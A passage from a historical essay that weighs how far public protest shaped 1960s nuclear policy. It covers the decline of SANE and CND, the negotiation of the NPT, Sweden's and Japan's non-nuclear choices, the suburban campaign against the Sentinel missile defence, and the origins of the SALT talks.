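Boyer first argues that two popular explanations cannot account for the rise and fall of activism, because the influences they describe were as much a part of life in 1960 as in 1970. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings about a threat too large to face, which he called "psychic numbing". Other writers blamed the Pentagon and the arms contractors for lulling the public. Boyer grants that both had some effect. He also rejects the view that people relaxed because the arms race had slowed, since both superpowers went on building and refining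 their weapons.

Boyer looks for explanations in what changed around 1963, beginning with a sense that the danger had passed. The treaties of the period looked like progress even where they limited little, and one disillusioned former government adviser dismissed them as cosmetics. Boyer does not think people were simply fooled, because fear depends on how likely war seems as well as on how many weapons exist, and war did seem less likely after the Cuban missile crisis.

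The public also had fewer reminders of the bomb. Once testing moved underground, fallout was no longer in the news, and the government, which had distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet in 1961, said much less about shelters. Novelists and film-makers lost interest too. The psychiatrist Jerome Frank observed in 1967 that people scarcely think about missiles they cannot see, feel, taste or smell.

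Boyer thinks that enthusiasm for nuclear power helped crowd out fear of nuclear war. By 1973 the United States had 37 nuclear power plants running and many more planned. Seaborg, still chairman of the AEC, promised cheap electricity, medical wonders and abundant crops. In a 1967 speech called "Need We Fear Our Nuclear Future?" he answered no, but never mentioned weapons. Boyer has plenty of evidence that officials and magazines talked this way, but much less that anyone worried less about war because they liked reactors. This link seems to me the weakest part of his case.

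Nuclear strategy, meanwhile, had become a specialist subject. Civilian experts at research institutes developed the theory with computer simulations and game theory, in a vocabulary that excluded most citizens from the debate. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained deterrence in 1967 as each side keeping enough weapons to destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so that neither has a reason to strike. This was reassuring, because it suggested that a large arsenal might prevent war, and it made disarmament seem less urgent.

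The final reason for the decline was the Vietnam War. People were dying in it every day, on television, and young men faced the draft. Donald Keys, SANE's executive director, wrote in 1966 that the group would much rather work on disarmament but had no real choice until the war ended. EBSCO's less high-minded account is that SANE took up Vietnam because it needed an issue that would bring in members and money. The war split the organisation. Its best-known figure, the paediatrician Benjamin Spock, moved towards the militant wing of the antiwar movement in 1967. Keys and Norman Cousins resigned, and Spock left soon afterwards.

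Boyer adds that younger radicals had turned away from the bomb before the war took over their attention. When SANE expelled communists in 1960, Linus Pauling resigned as a director and the student branch broke away. Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the main campus organisation of the New Left, then set out to be the opposite of SANE, open to anybody and suspicious of famous sponsors. Its organisers went into poor neighbourhoods and found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race. The arms race was also the one subject on which SDS trusted the government. Its 1963 manifesto cited the test ban as evidence that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war, and concluded that radicals should concentrate on American intervention abroad.

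The timing makes the Vietnam War a weaker explanation for the movement's decline than is often assumed. The United States escalated the war in February 1965, after the Student Peace Union had disbanded. Some activists did switch earlier, including a disarmament group at the University of Wisconsin that dropped the nuclear issue in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. The war better explains why the movement failed to recover in the later 1960s.

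### What happened in Britain

Britain is a good test of Boyer's account because it sent no combat troops to Vietnam and had ended conscription. If the war had been the main cause of the decline, CND should have held up better than SANE, but CND declined at least as early.

Peers (1963) wrote in *The Impasse of CND* that the campaign had probably stopped growing. This was in the spring, before either the test ban or the American escalation. He traced CND's troubles to the Labour Party, which had voted for unilateral disarmament in 1960 and reversed the vote a year later. The Committee of 100, a more militant group that organised sit-downs, was also collapsing. In September 1962 it sought pledges from at least 7,000 people to sit down outside the Air Ministry, but it received 4,000 and the sit-down never took place. Peers put the London demonstrations during the Cuban missile crisis at 10,000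 people, which he thought generous, and described how helpless activists felt when they found that five years of marching had given them no influence over a war decision. He was a young socialist who wanted CND to join workers' struggles, so he had his own reasons for calling it a failure, but he wrote too early for later events to have shaped his judgement.

Peace Magazine's *Over Twenty Years of the CND in Britain* lists the causes in much the same order, from Labour's reversal to Vietnam, and adds the tough prison sentences given for civil disobedience. *That Cuba Feeling* (Anderson, 2012) argues that the missile crisis discouraged activists by making demonstrations look futile and by suggesting that the superpowers' leaders would not, in the end, start a nuclear war.

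Opinion polls support the second half of that argument. In the spring of 1963, six months after the crisis, Gallup found British concern about nuclear weapons at its lowest since 1957. The test ban had not yet been agreed, and both superpowers had been exploding bombs in the atmosphere only a few months earlier. The British evidence therefore fits well with the explanation that people felt war had become less likely, though Cuba seems to have produced that feeling before any treaty did. Tests disappeared from view too late to start the decline, but their disappearance may have prolonged it. Enthusiasm for nuclear power is a poor explanation, because Britain opened its first large nuclear power station in 1956, amid great national pride, and CND grew rapidly over the next five years.

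The British case also points to defeat as a reason for decline, which Boyer's list leaves out. CND had relied heavily on winning over one party, and when that failed it had no other plausible route to power. Both movements shrank, even though the Americans had obtained much of what they asked for on testing and the British had obtained nothing on British weapons.

In *The campaign and the new movements, 1964–79*, Shaw (2025) writes that Labour's manifesto for the 1964 election attacked Polaris, the submarine missile system Britain was buying from the United States, in language much like CND's. The Conservatives responded with a poster of a lolling protester, on which they boasted of having signed the test ban treaty. Labour won, but Harold Wilson kept Polaris, reducing the planned submarines from five to four. Shaw thinks the decline in activism left little to stop officials and military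 chiefs from persuading him to keep it. This is decent evidence that ministers felt free of pressure from the movement by 1964. Britain, which would be one of the NPT's sponsors, therefore entered the negotiations with its own new nuclear force on order.

### The Irish resolution and China's first bomb

The idea of a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came from Ireland, a small neutral country whose foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began proposing one at the United Nations in 1958. In December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution that contained the core of the later treaty: states with nuclear weapons would not hand them over or help others make them, and states without them would not make or acquire them. Aiken made his proposal at the height of the fallout scare, so protest may have helped him get a hearing. But the resolution was not binding, and little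 followed for several years.

Officials in Washington were already worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. A secret study that McNamara gave Kennedy in early 1963 named eight states that might have the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. According to Asterisk, McNamara also expected the cost of a weapon to fall by a factor of two to five, which would bring it within reach of many more countries.

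China tested its first bomb in October 1964. According to Cameron, this alarmed the Americans much more than the French test of 1960 because the CIA regarded China as a country "near the margin of bare subsistence", and if such a country could build a bomb, so could dozens of others. President Johnson asked a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, what to do. The committee warned that if India and Egypt acquired nuclear weapons, American influence in Asia and the Middle East would decline, and West Germany and other European countries could hardly be expected not to follow. It wanted a much more serious effort against proliferation.

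In these documents, officials argue for nonproliferation in terms of power. A nuclear-armed regional state could defy Washington or drag it into a war with Moscow, and the Soviet government had the same worry about states defying it or drawing it into a war with the United States. Public opinion could still have played some part, but the motives that officials recorded are enough to explain the policy without it. In the test ban files, by contrast, Eisenhower and Dulles repeatedly discuss what the world thinks of them.

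### The quarrel over NATO's weapons

By 1965 both superpowers wanted a treaty, but they could not agree on one for more than a year because of West Germany. The United States had been planning a multilateral force, a fleet of missile-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, to give the West Germans a share in nuclear defence while keeping an American veto over any launch. Moscow saw it as a way of giving West Germany control of nuclear weapons. The American draft treaty of August 1965 would have allowed such a force, but the Soviet draft of September would have banned it.

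The United States and the Soviet Union settled their dispute over nuclear sharing in NATO in the second half of 1966. Cameron attributes the compromise to new evidence that India was moving towards a weapon while China went on testing. The Americans dropped the multilateral force without having to renounce it publicly. The Soviets accepted that West Germany would have a permanent seat on NATO's new Nuclear Planning Group, where allies could discuss nuclear policy. The negotiators worded Articles I and II loosely enough that they did not prohibit the existing arrangement under which allied troops trained to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime, and the Soviets stopped asking for more explicit wording.

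The American peace movement had little to do with this, as SANE's records show. In July 1966, as the two governments were approaching their compromise, the agenda of SANE's executive board was almost entirely about Vietnam. Boyer found "Disarmament-Nuclear Tests-Non-Proliferation" listed as item 9. The board discussed it briefly and noted that Vietnam must come first.

CND opposed the multilateral force, and from the beginning it had asked Britain not to supply nuclear weapons to any other country. Article I of the treaty requires something close to this, but governments agreed to it several years after the marches had peaked, while bargaining over Germany and India.

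### What the treaty asked of each side

By August 1967, when the superpowers presented identical drafts with one article left blank, they had agreed on the treaty's central promises. Under Article I, the nuclear powers promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear states make them, and under Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to receive or make them. The rest of the negotiation was mainly about what the non-nuclear states would have to accept and what they would get in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

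Article III, on safeguards, had been left blank. As adopted, it obliges non-nuclear members to accept full-scope IAEA safeguards, and obliges every member to attach safeguards to its nuclear exports to non-nuclear states. West Germany, Italy and their neighbours already had a shared inspectorate, Euratom, and did not want a second set of inspectors who might steal commercial secrets. They also resented being inspected when the nuclear powers were exempt. The final wording let states negotiate with the IAEA as a group, and the United States and Britain offered to open their civil plants to inspection. Article III specified what material the safeguards must cover but left the working rules to be negotiated later.

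Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Governments often present this as the reward for giving up the bomb. Cameron, drawing on the political scientist Dane Swango, doubts that the reward was large. Members of the treaty could still cooperate with states outside it, and the United States was reluctant to give extra help to countries that joined or to cut off important ones, such as Brazil, that refused.

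In Article VI, all members promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but the article sets no deadline for an agreement. India, Sweden and other non-aligned countries at the Geneva talks had asked the nuclear powers to commit to specific steps, such as a complete test ban or a halt to the production of bomb material. The superpowers refused to tie the treaty to any of these.

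The non-nuclear states did get some means of keeping up the pressure. The treaty provides for a conference to review how well members are keeping their promises. The treaty itself was to run for only 25 years before members decided whether to extend it. The General Assembly endorsed it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, and the first governments signed on 1 July.

### Superpower interest and the demands of other states

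Superpower interest explains most of the treaty, including when serious negotiations began, what broke the deadlock, and why the central promises are worded as they are. The demands of non-nuclear states explain Articles IV and VI, the review conferences and the limited term. Without those concessions fewer states would have joined, but most of them required little of the superpowers. Cameron cites the scholar Matthew Harries, who found that enough non-nuclear governments valued the treaty for their own security to accept vague language on disarmament. A state that had no plans for a bomb gained a good deal if its neighbours promised not to build one either. Article VI helped its leaders present the treaty at home as better than accepting second-class status.

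That last point suggests that public opinion may have had a small influence on the NPT. Governments needed Article VI partly because their voters and parliaments disliked a treaty that let five countries keep the bomb. Some of the diplomats who pressed hardest for disarmament, notably Sweden's Alva Myrdal, represented countries where opposition to nuclear weapons had become respectable in the previous decade. Protest may also have helped a little indirectly, to the extent that it contributed to the 1963 test ban. Cameron regards the test ban as part of an unspoken bargain in which West Germany stayed non-nuclear and the Soviets left West Berlin alone, and that bargain made the NPT easier to reach.

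Even so, I think a treaty much like this one would have emerged without any protest. The NPT mostly restrained other countries, which is probably why the superpowers wanted it without public pressure. It shows that governments can conclude a major nuclear agreement when there is little protest, but it is weak evidence of whether they would limit their own arsenals under the same conditions.

The treaty was also weaker in 1968 than it later became. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa stayed out, along with France and China, and West Germany did not ratify until 1975. Asterisk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". Among the states that might have built a bomb but did not, most made that choice at home, and protesters have a better claim to have influenced those decisions.

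### Sweden's decision against the bomb

Wittner argues that in the late 1950s and early 1960s, governments that wanted the bomb, including those of West Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, reluctantly gave up on acquiring it under heavy pressure from "waves of anti-nuclear protests".

Switzerland is a weak example of public opposition leading to nuclear restraint. Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons in 1962 by almost two to one, and the government kept open the option of acquiring them for years afterwards. Cameron emphasises that West Germany depended on American protection, and that a German bomb would have put at risk the American promise to keep a large force there.

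McNamara's list of eight states offers a rough test of the wider argument. China, Israel, India and South Africa went on to build nuclear weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. The four that did not all had active movements against the bomb, which fits Wittner's argument. But Australia, Japan and West Germany were also allies of the United States, a nuclear power pledged by treaty to defend them. Sweden was neutral and had no such treaty, so it is the best case for judging whether domestic opposition had an effect.

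Swedish defence researchers began studying atomic weapons in 1945. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, argued publicly that Sweden needed small nuclear weapons to use against an invading force. The Conservatives agreed, and so did Herbert Tingsten, the editor of the country's leading liberal newspaper. The prime minister, Tage Erlander, leaned the same way at first. Sweden had its own uranium and was designing reactors that could make plutonium without foreign fuel, so building the weapons was a real option.

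The most important opposition came from within Erlander's Social Democratic party. Its women's federation came out against a Swedish bomb in 1956, and the foreign minister, Östen Undén, was firmly opposed. Writers, clergy and pacifists campaigned outside the party, and in 1958 some of them formed an action group against the bomb. In 1957 about 40 per cent of Swedes favoured acquiring nuclear weapons and 36 per cent were against. By the early 1960s a majority was against and support had fallen to about a fifth.

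Erlander faced a split over the bomb that could have put his party out of government. To avoid this, a party committee, with the young Olof Palme as its secretary, recommended in 1959 that Sweden postpone the decision. In the meantime scientists could continue research into protection against nuclear attack, which also taught them a good deal about how to design a weapon. Postponement was easy to accept because Sweden did not yet have the plutonium for a bomb. Wittner's dating is too early, because Sweden only postponed its decision during the years of protest. It gave up the option in 1968, when parliament adopted a new defence policy and the government signed the NPT.

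Several other things changed during the delay. The armed forces realised that a nuclear programme would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons, and by the mid-1960s the commanders had largely stopped pressing for it. Strategists had come to doubt that a few dozen small weapons would deter the Soviet Union, and feared that they might provoke an attack. American reactors and enriched fuel became cheaper than the Swedish design, but Sweden could use the fuel only for peaceful purposes.

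A 1960 American policy paper ruled out helping Sweden get nuclear weapons, but it also said that the United States should be ready to help defend Sweden against a Soviet attack. Swedish officers had good reason to suspect that the United States was prepared to help. Sweden was therefore less of an exception to the rule about American protection than its neutrality implied.

Cost, strategy and American policy alone could probably have ended Sweden's programme in 1968. They were much weaker reasons in 1958, when the supreme commander wanted the bomb, the prime minister, Tage Erlander, was sympathetic and the public was evenly divided. Without the revolt in his party, Erlander might well have committed Sweden to building weapons then, and governments find it hard to abandon a programme already under way. So I think the opponents deserve considerable credit for the delay, which gave the other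 reasons time to become stronger. They achieved it mostly by working through a governing party that needed their support. CND had also tried to work through a party in Britain, but Labour was in opposition and Britain already had the bomb.

### Japan's non-nuclear principles

Japan had a larger movement and stronger public feeling against nuclear weapons, after Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the *Lucky Dragon*. In December 1967 the prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told parliament that Japan would not make nuclear weapons, possess them or allow them into the country. Wittner presents these three principles as the response of a government badly shaken by popular protest.

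The organised movement was weak by then. It had split in the early 1960s because, as Vanni notes, the Japanese Communist Party condemned American tests but refused to condemn Soviet ones. Sato still had to reckon with a settled public aversion to nuclear weapons, which did not depend on organised protest. He was also negotiating the return of Okinawa, where the United States kept nuclear weapons, and many Japanese wanted an assurance that the weapons would be removed.

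Sato himself, however, told American officials privately after China's test that if China had the bomb, it was only common sense for Japan to have one too. President Johnson responded in January 1965 by assuring him that the United States would defend Japan. When Sato set out his nuclear policy more fully in early 1968, he listed reliance on the American deterrent alongside the three principles. Under American protection Japan did not need a bomb, and public feeling made pursuing one politically dangerous. Because both factors were present from the start, their separate effects are harder to judge than in Sweden.

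The promise not to allow nuclear weapons into the country was the one that conflicted with the alliance, so it gives some idea of how far public opinion could bind the government. American warships carrying nuclear weapons continued to call at Japanese ports under a secret understanding. In 1969 Sato also secretly agreed that the United States could bring nuclear weapons back to Okinawa in an emergency.

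## The protests against the Sentinel missile defence, 1967 to 1969

By 1968 the groups that had campaigned against fallout were small and mostly busy with Vietnam. That autumn, homeowners, village boards and a few physicists in American suburbs began to protest against the Army's plan to station nuclear-armed interceptors near them. The interceptors were part of Sentinel, a missile defence system that Congress had already begun to fund. Within three months of the first headlines in Chicago, the government stopped work on Sentinel, and five weeks later President Nixon moved the planned missile sites away from the cities.

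### A thin shield against China

Sentinel had two kinds of interceptor, and both carried nuclear warheads because engineers could not yet reliably steer one missile into another. Spartan, with a range of about 400 miles, would destroy attacking warheads in space. Sprint, a short-range missile that accelerated extremely fast, would intercept them after they re-entered the atmosphere, where air resistance slows light decoys and leaves only the real warheads as targets. Minutes of the National Security Council (1969) give Spartan's warhead as four megatons and Sprint's as two kilotons. Spartans at about a dozen bases could cover the whole country thinly. A Sprint could protect only the area around it, so planners reserved Sprints for Sentinel's own radars and for the fields of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force.

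The Army had wanted to deploy a missile defence since 1960, but Robert McNamara kept refusing. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) gives his reasons: the equipment would soon be obsolete, other measures would save more American lives for the money, and the Soviet Union would respond with more missiles. President Johnson overruled him in 1967. China had exploded its first hydrogen bomb that June, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected the American argument that both countries should limit their defences. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and several powerful committee chairmen were demanding a decision.

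An election was also coming. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel recount in *Advising or Legitimizing* that on 14 September 1967 Nixon, who hoped to be the Republican candidate, threatened to attack Johnson over missile defence, much as Kennedy had used a supposed "missile gap" in 1960. Four days later McNamara announced Sentinel in a speech that argued mostly against missile defence. He justified it as a thin shield against China, which had no long-range missiles yet but might soon have a few. Time's *The ABM* reported that people joked it was a defence against Republicans. Sentinel was a compromise that gave the Chiefs a system they could hope to enlarge but posed little threat to the much bigger Soviet force.

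On 15 November the Army named the first ten areas it would survey for bases. Eight were near big cities: Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Detroit, Honolulu, New York, Salt Lake City and Seattle. A thin shield did not require bases so close, since a Spartan could defend a city from a few hundred miles away. *Stopping Sentinel*, Primack and von Hippel's account of the protests, attributes the choice to John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, and his deputy, Daniel Fink. The only advantage they can find in urban sites is that the Army could later use them for a thick defence against the Soviet Union. *Modified Sentinel System* (Kissinger 1969), a secret memorandum to Nixon, supports the technical part of this argument, explaining that radars more than about 50 miles from a city could not control the Sprints that a thick defence would put around it. Fink later said he would have accepted sites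 further out if he had foreseen "the outcry of the cities".

### Bethe and Garwin's argument

Many of the government's scientific advisers thought the decision was a mistake. Before the decision, McNamara had gathered the past presidential science advisers and the past and present heads of Pentagon research to give Johnson their views, and everyone except Foster advised against deployment. Some advisers then took the argument to the public. The most influential statement among scientists was an article in the March 1968 issue of *Scientific American* by Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had helped build the atomic bomb, and Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM.

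Bethe and Garwin argued that an attacker could defeat Sentinel cheaply. Spartan would have to pick out its targets in space, where a light balloon travels alongside a real warhead because there is no air to slow it, and clouds of metal wire can hide both from radar. The attacker could also explode a warhead at high altitude to black out the radars for a time, or fire more warheads than the defence had interceptors. China could plan these countermeasures before it built its missiles. In his memorandum, Kissinger called criticisms of this kind "generally correct", though he still expected the system to stop the first, unsophisticated Chinese missiles.

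The other objection was that missile defence would drive the arms race. A cautious government has to assume that its opponent's defence will work, so it builds more weapons to get through. The United States had already done this in response to the Soviet defence around Moscow. That system was rudimentary and had fewer than 100 interceptors, yet the Pentagon used it to justify thousands of MIRVs, warheads that share a missile but are each aimed at a different target.

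These arguments had little effect in Congress at first. In June 1968, three months after the article appeared, the Senate voted by a wide margin against delaying Sentinel for a year.

### Seattle and the Chicago suburbs

Seattle had long expected to turn Fort Lawton, an old Army base in a populated district, into a park. The Army stopped the transfer in April 1967, and in November it became clear that the Army wanted the land for a Sentinel base. Newell Mack, a graduate student in biophysics, wrote to newspapers and officials in other cities and found that at least seven of the first ten sites were very close to population centres. He and other scientists at the University of Washington briefed the mayor and citizens' groups. They argued that a base would make Seattle a "megaton magnet", an especially attractive target, and that the Spartan missile's range allowed the Army to put the base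 elsewhere.

By the autumn of 1968 the opposition in Seattle included the local Audubon Society and the Junior Chamber of Commerce. Senator Henry Jackson, for years one of the staunchest supporters of missile defence, helped persuade the Army to move the site to Bainbridge Island in Puget Sound. Residents there, including a hawkish Republican congressman, also objected.

Physicists started the protest in Chicago. In late October 1968 John Erskine of Argonne National Laboratory, a government centre for civilian nuclear research, read in his local paper that the Army was considering missile sites in the western suburbs. He belonged to a group of colleagues who had discussed arms control over lunch for several years. Some of them did not mind a thin missile defence, but none saw a reason to keep nuclear warheads inside a metropolitan area. They studied the subject for two weeks and then called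 friends in the press. The story ran in Chicago under two-inch headlines on the morning of 15 November, and Erskine received calls all evening.

One possible site was the town dump in Westchester. A woman collecting signatures said she would rather have the dump because it would become a golf course in twenty years or so, while missiles would stay and hurt property values. If the first accident happened there, she added, "we won't be around to tell about it". The village board called a meeting for 3 December and invited the Army, which declined because information about the sites was classified. Two Argonne physicists spoke instead. Nearly 400 people came, and all but about 25 raised their hands against the base. Nine days later the Army chose an abandoned missile base near Libertyville, north of the city.

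Libertyville was more conservative, and its mayor thought that residents should trust the military's judgement. This time the Army was more careful and sent Foster and Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird, the manager of Sentinel, to a public briefing on 19 December. They insisted that the base had to be as close to Chicago as possible. Foster admitted that the shield might "thicken" into a defence against Soviet missiles, and Starbird declared, "There cannot be an accidental nuclear explosion." The physicists handed out maps of the sixty square miles that one warhead would flatten and burn. After the two officials left for Washington, the physicists quoted the government's admission, in its own handbook on nuclear weapons, that an accident was always possible.

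A township supervisor complained that the scientists "made flat statements and didn't back them up," but was repeating their arguments within days. The Army sent a team around the county to answer the scientists' arguments, but gave up after about a month.

### Why residents and scientists objected

Residents had practical reasons to object that did not require an opinion on nuclear strategy. In early 1969, Time listed their complaints: the Army was taking desirable land, the missiles might be unsafe, and the base would make their town a target in a war. A Chicago headline described Westchester's position as "Anywhere Except Near Us".

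Most of the scientists worried far more about the arms race than about an explosion in the suburbs, which they considered very unlikely. David Inglis, who led the Argonne group, said they had raised the possibility to "wake people up". Alvin Saperstein, a physicist who campaigned in Detroit, told Time that if the system were effective he would "live with the damn thing in my back yard".

Primack and von Hippel defend the Argonne physicists' emphasis on accidents. The physicists saw no benefit to weigh against even a small chance of catastrophe, and they thought the people who would bear the risk should have a say. That is a fair defence of telling residents about the danger, but the argument had a weakness as a way of stopping missile defence. The government could answer it by moving the missiles, and the scientists themselves had explained that Spartan's range made this possible.

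### The halt and the change to Safeguard

Near Boston, where construction had begun, residents led the opposition because the politically active scientists were too busy travelling to Washington. On 29 January 1969, more than 2,000 people attended an Army briefing in the town of Reading. The next morning, Patrick Friel, a former Army research official, wrote to Foster that the audience was extremely well informed and would not accept weak answers. He thought that if people across the country felt the same way, Congress might well "have to act to cancel the system".

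Politicians reacted quickly. Senator Edward Kennedy asked the new defence secretary, Melvin Laird, to stop deployment until he had reviewed it. *Defence by A.B.M* (1969), in The Press, reports that a Massachusetts Republican on the House Armed Services Committee took the matter to its chairman, Mendel Rivers. Rivers demanded a "definite statement" of the administration's intentions before his committee would approve more money. Senator Charles Percy of Illinois was getting 750 to 1,000 letters a week, nearly all against the system. Laird halted Sentinel on 6 February. Kissinger later wrote that the purpose was "to pull the teeth of public criticism".

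On 14 March Nixon announced that Safeguard would replace Sentinel. It would use the same interceptors and radars at up to twelve sites, the first two protecting Minuteman missiles in Montana and North Dakota. The White House transcript, *Press Conference No. 4 of the President of the United States* (1969), records Nixon saying that no system could adequately defend the cities and that trying to do so would provoke Moscow. He mentioned the recent controversy but did not give it as a reason for moving the sites.

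The change had a strategic rationale. A missile silo can survive explosions that would destroy a city, and the defence has to save only enough missiles to strike back. The Soviet Union was also building missiles that might threaten the silos. But the secret papers suggest that this rationale alone did not decide the matter. Kissinger told Nixon on 5 March that none of the Joint Chiefs yet wanted to plan a significant defence of Minuteman. At the National Security Council that day, the deputy defence secretary, David Packard, opened by admitting that there was "no simple rationale or basis for going ahead". Five days later Bryce Harlow, Nixon's adviser on Congress, reported that Johnson's system had "no chance whatsoever" in the Senate and that even the modified plan would currently lose by 58 votes to 42.

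Moving the sites removed much of the local opposition. The Historic American Engineering Record's *Safeguard* describes a meeting of several hundred people in Fargo, North Dakota, who thought fallout over wheatland was no better than fallout over cities. In May 1970 organisers hoped for 2,000 demonstrators at one construction site, but Army engineers counted 500. By 1974 four out of five people interviewed near the base thought the project was good for local business and employment. The Federation of American Scientists (1969) still opposed the system but conceded that the new version was "perhaps less provocative".

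### The tied vote in the Senate

With the missiles out of the suburbs, the argument turned to whether Safeguard would work, and the scientists' evidence mattered more. In 1968 the Senate Armed Services Committee had heard no witnesses against Sentinel. From March 1969 a Foreign Relations subcommittee questioned a series of critics, including former presidential science advisers. When senators asked Packard which independent scientists he had consulted, he named Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist at Stanford. Panofsky testified two days later that the two men had met by chance at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then explained why he thought Safeguard was unwise.

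The Armed Services Committee approved Safeguard by only ten votes to seven. According to a Canadian diplomatic cable described in the University of Toronto's *Washington, DC to External- Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*, the dissenters planned a minority report, the first against a major defence system that most commentators could remember. The full Senate voted in August. The table compares the main votes of 1968, 1969 and 1970, using roll calls from Voteview, including *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*.

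| Date | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June 1968 | Delay Sentinel's deployment for a year | 34 | 52 |
| 24 June 1968 | Remove Sentinel's construction money | 12 | 72 |
| 6 August 1969 | Bar all spending on Safeguard, including research | 11 | 89 |
| 6 August 1969 | Bar spending on Safeguard but allow research on other missile defences | 50 | 50 |
| 6 August 1969 | Allow research but bar deployment | 49 | 51 |
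| 12 August 1970 | Remove money for additional Safeguard sites | 47 | 52 |

An amendment needs a majority, so the 50–50 vote had already defeated the one against Safeguard, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* points out. Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote only made the result 50 to 51, although many accounts credit him with saving Safeguard by breaking the tie.

Opposition had grown greatly since June 1968, and party politics may explain part of the increase. Democrats who voted against Sentinel in 1968 were opposing their own president, but by 1969 the president was Nixon. Hubert Humphrey did not campaign against Sentinel as the Democratic candidate in 1968, but he came out against it the following February. But the Republican John Sherman Cooper helped lead the opposition in both years, and Harlow's estimate shows that Nixon could not count on the Senate before he began lobbying for Safeguard.

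### Would Sentinel have failed without the protests?

Sentinel's opponents also had other reasons for wanting to stop it, which might have been enough on their own. In *Safeguard and National Priorities*, a speech to the Senate, Muskie (1969), a leading Democrat, cited the strain of Vietnam, unmet needs at home and a price of $6 billion to $7 billion. He also doubted that the system would work and feared it would provoke the Soviet Union. He did not complain about missiles near houses, an objection that would have been out of date by then.

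The government's own experts shared many of the technical doubts. One Army analysis found that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. Congress limited the system to a small part of what Nixon had planned. The only site the Army completed, in North Dakota, became fully operational on 28 September 1975, after the government had spent more than $30 billion in 2010 prices. Congress voted almost immediately to shut it down. Burr, in *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (2000), calls this the first time Congress had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own. Spinardi finds it harder to explain why Safeguard was approved than why it was cancelled.

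Technical weakness is therefore a good explanation for the end of Safeguard in 1975, but a poorer one for the halt to Sentinel in February 1969. When the Senate voted for Sentinel in June 1968, the war was at its height, the budget was already under strain and Bethe and Garwin had published their article. The situation changed over the next eight months, as the Army began acquiring land near cities and a new president took office. Nixon might have reviewed the programme in any case, but he had campaigned on a "security gap" with the Soviet Union, and by Spinardi's account he disliked giving up a weapons programme unilaterally. Without the suburban protests, he would probably have kept Sentinel going for at least another year, with a base under construction outside Boston.

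Primack and von Hippel credit the Argonne physicists, whom they plainly admire, most for the halt. Consistent with this, a contemporary Pentagon study found that newspapers which had supported Sentinel began to oppose it in late 1968, when "a group of nuclear physicists" started the protests in Chicago. The protests also helped the technical critics by making missile defence a national issue on which senators wanted independent advice.

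### Influence on a weapon and influence on a treaty

The case that the public influenced policy is unusually strong for Sentinel. The protests came before the halt, officials discussed the opposition in private, and the government took the missiles away, as suburban residents had asked. The government could do this alone, whereas a treaty also required the Soviet Union to agree.

Many of the scientists wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, though the residents had not asked for a treaty. The protests cannot have given Washington the idea, because Johnson and McNamara had proposed such limits to Moscow before the Army named any Sentinel sites. The immediate result of the protests was that the United States relocated the missile defence and kept building it. The close Senate votes may still have affected the later negotiations with Moscow, but the evidence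 for that has to come from the negotiations themselves.

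## How SALT I and the ABM Treaty came about, 1967 to 1972

American and Soviet delegations opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, three months after the Senate narrowly approved Safeguard. The United States had first proposed the talks almost three years earlier, when the strongest political pressure on missile defence came from those who wanted to build it.

### The American proposal of 1967

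The National Academies' *Strategic Defensive Arms Control* recounts that Robert McNamara argued against missile defence because it would provoke the other side into adding missiles. By 1966, however, the Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, and the Army, the Joint Chiefs and a growing number in Congress wanted an American system in response. President Johnson was inclined to agree with them. McNamara suggested budgeting money for the system but not spending it until the government had asked Moscow about limits on both sides. Johnson announced this plan in January 1967.

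Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, replied in March that he would discuss offensive and defensive missiles together. When he met Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June, he would not set a date and still saw little reason to limit defences. Johnson then approved Sentinel. Nine months after Sentinel was announced, the Soviets agreed to talk, and Johnson announced this on 1 July 1968, at the signing of the NPT. The two governments planned to announce on 21 August that talks would open in September, but that day Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia and Washington postponed the talks. Johnson tried to revive them in his last months in office, but by then he could not commit his successor.

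Moscow had also agreed to negotiate before the Chicago protests of November 1968, so the protests do not explain its decision either. Congress influenced the talks at this stage mainly by demanding a missile defence, which McNamara hoped to hold off by proposing limits.

It is less clear why Moscow changed its mind between 1967 and 1968. Its missile force was catching up, so a freeze would no longer lock it into second place. It also faced an American missile defence that the Senate had just refused to delay. The Nixon administration later argued that funding Safeguard gave the Soviets a reason to negotiate. The timing in 1968 is equally consistent with that argument and with the Soviets negotiating because they were nearing parity.

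### What Nixon and Kissinger wanted

Nixon had criticised arms control in his 1968 campaign and called for nuclear superiority. As president, he wanted to stop the growth of the Soviet missile force. According to Cameron, he and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, also planned at first to use the prospect of negotiations to persuade Moscow to press North Vietnam for a settlement.

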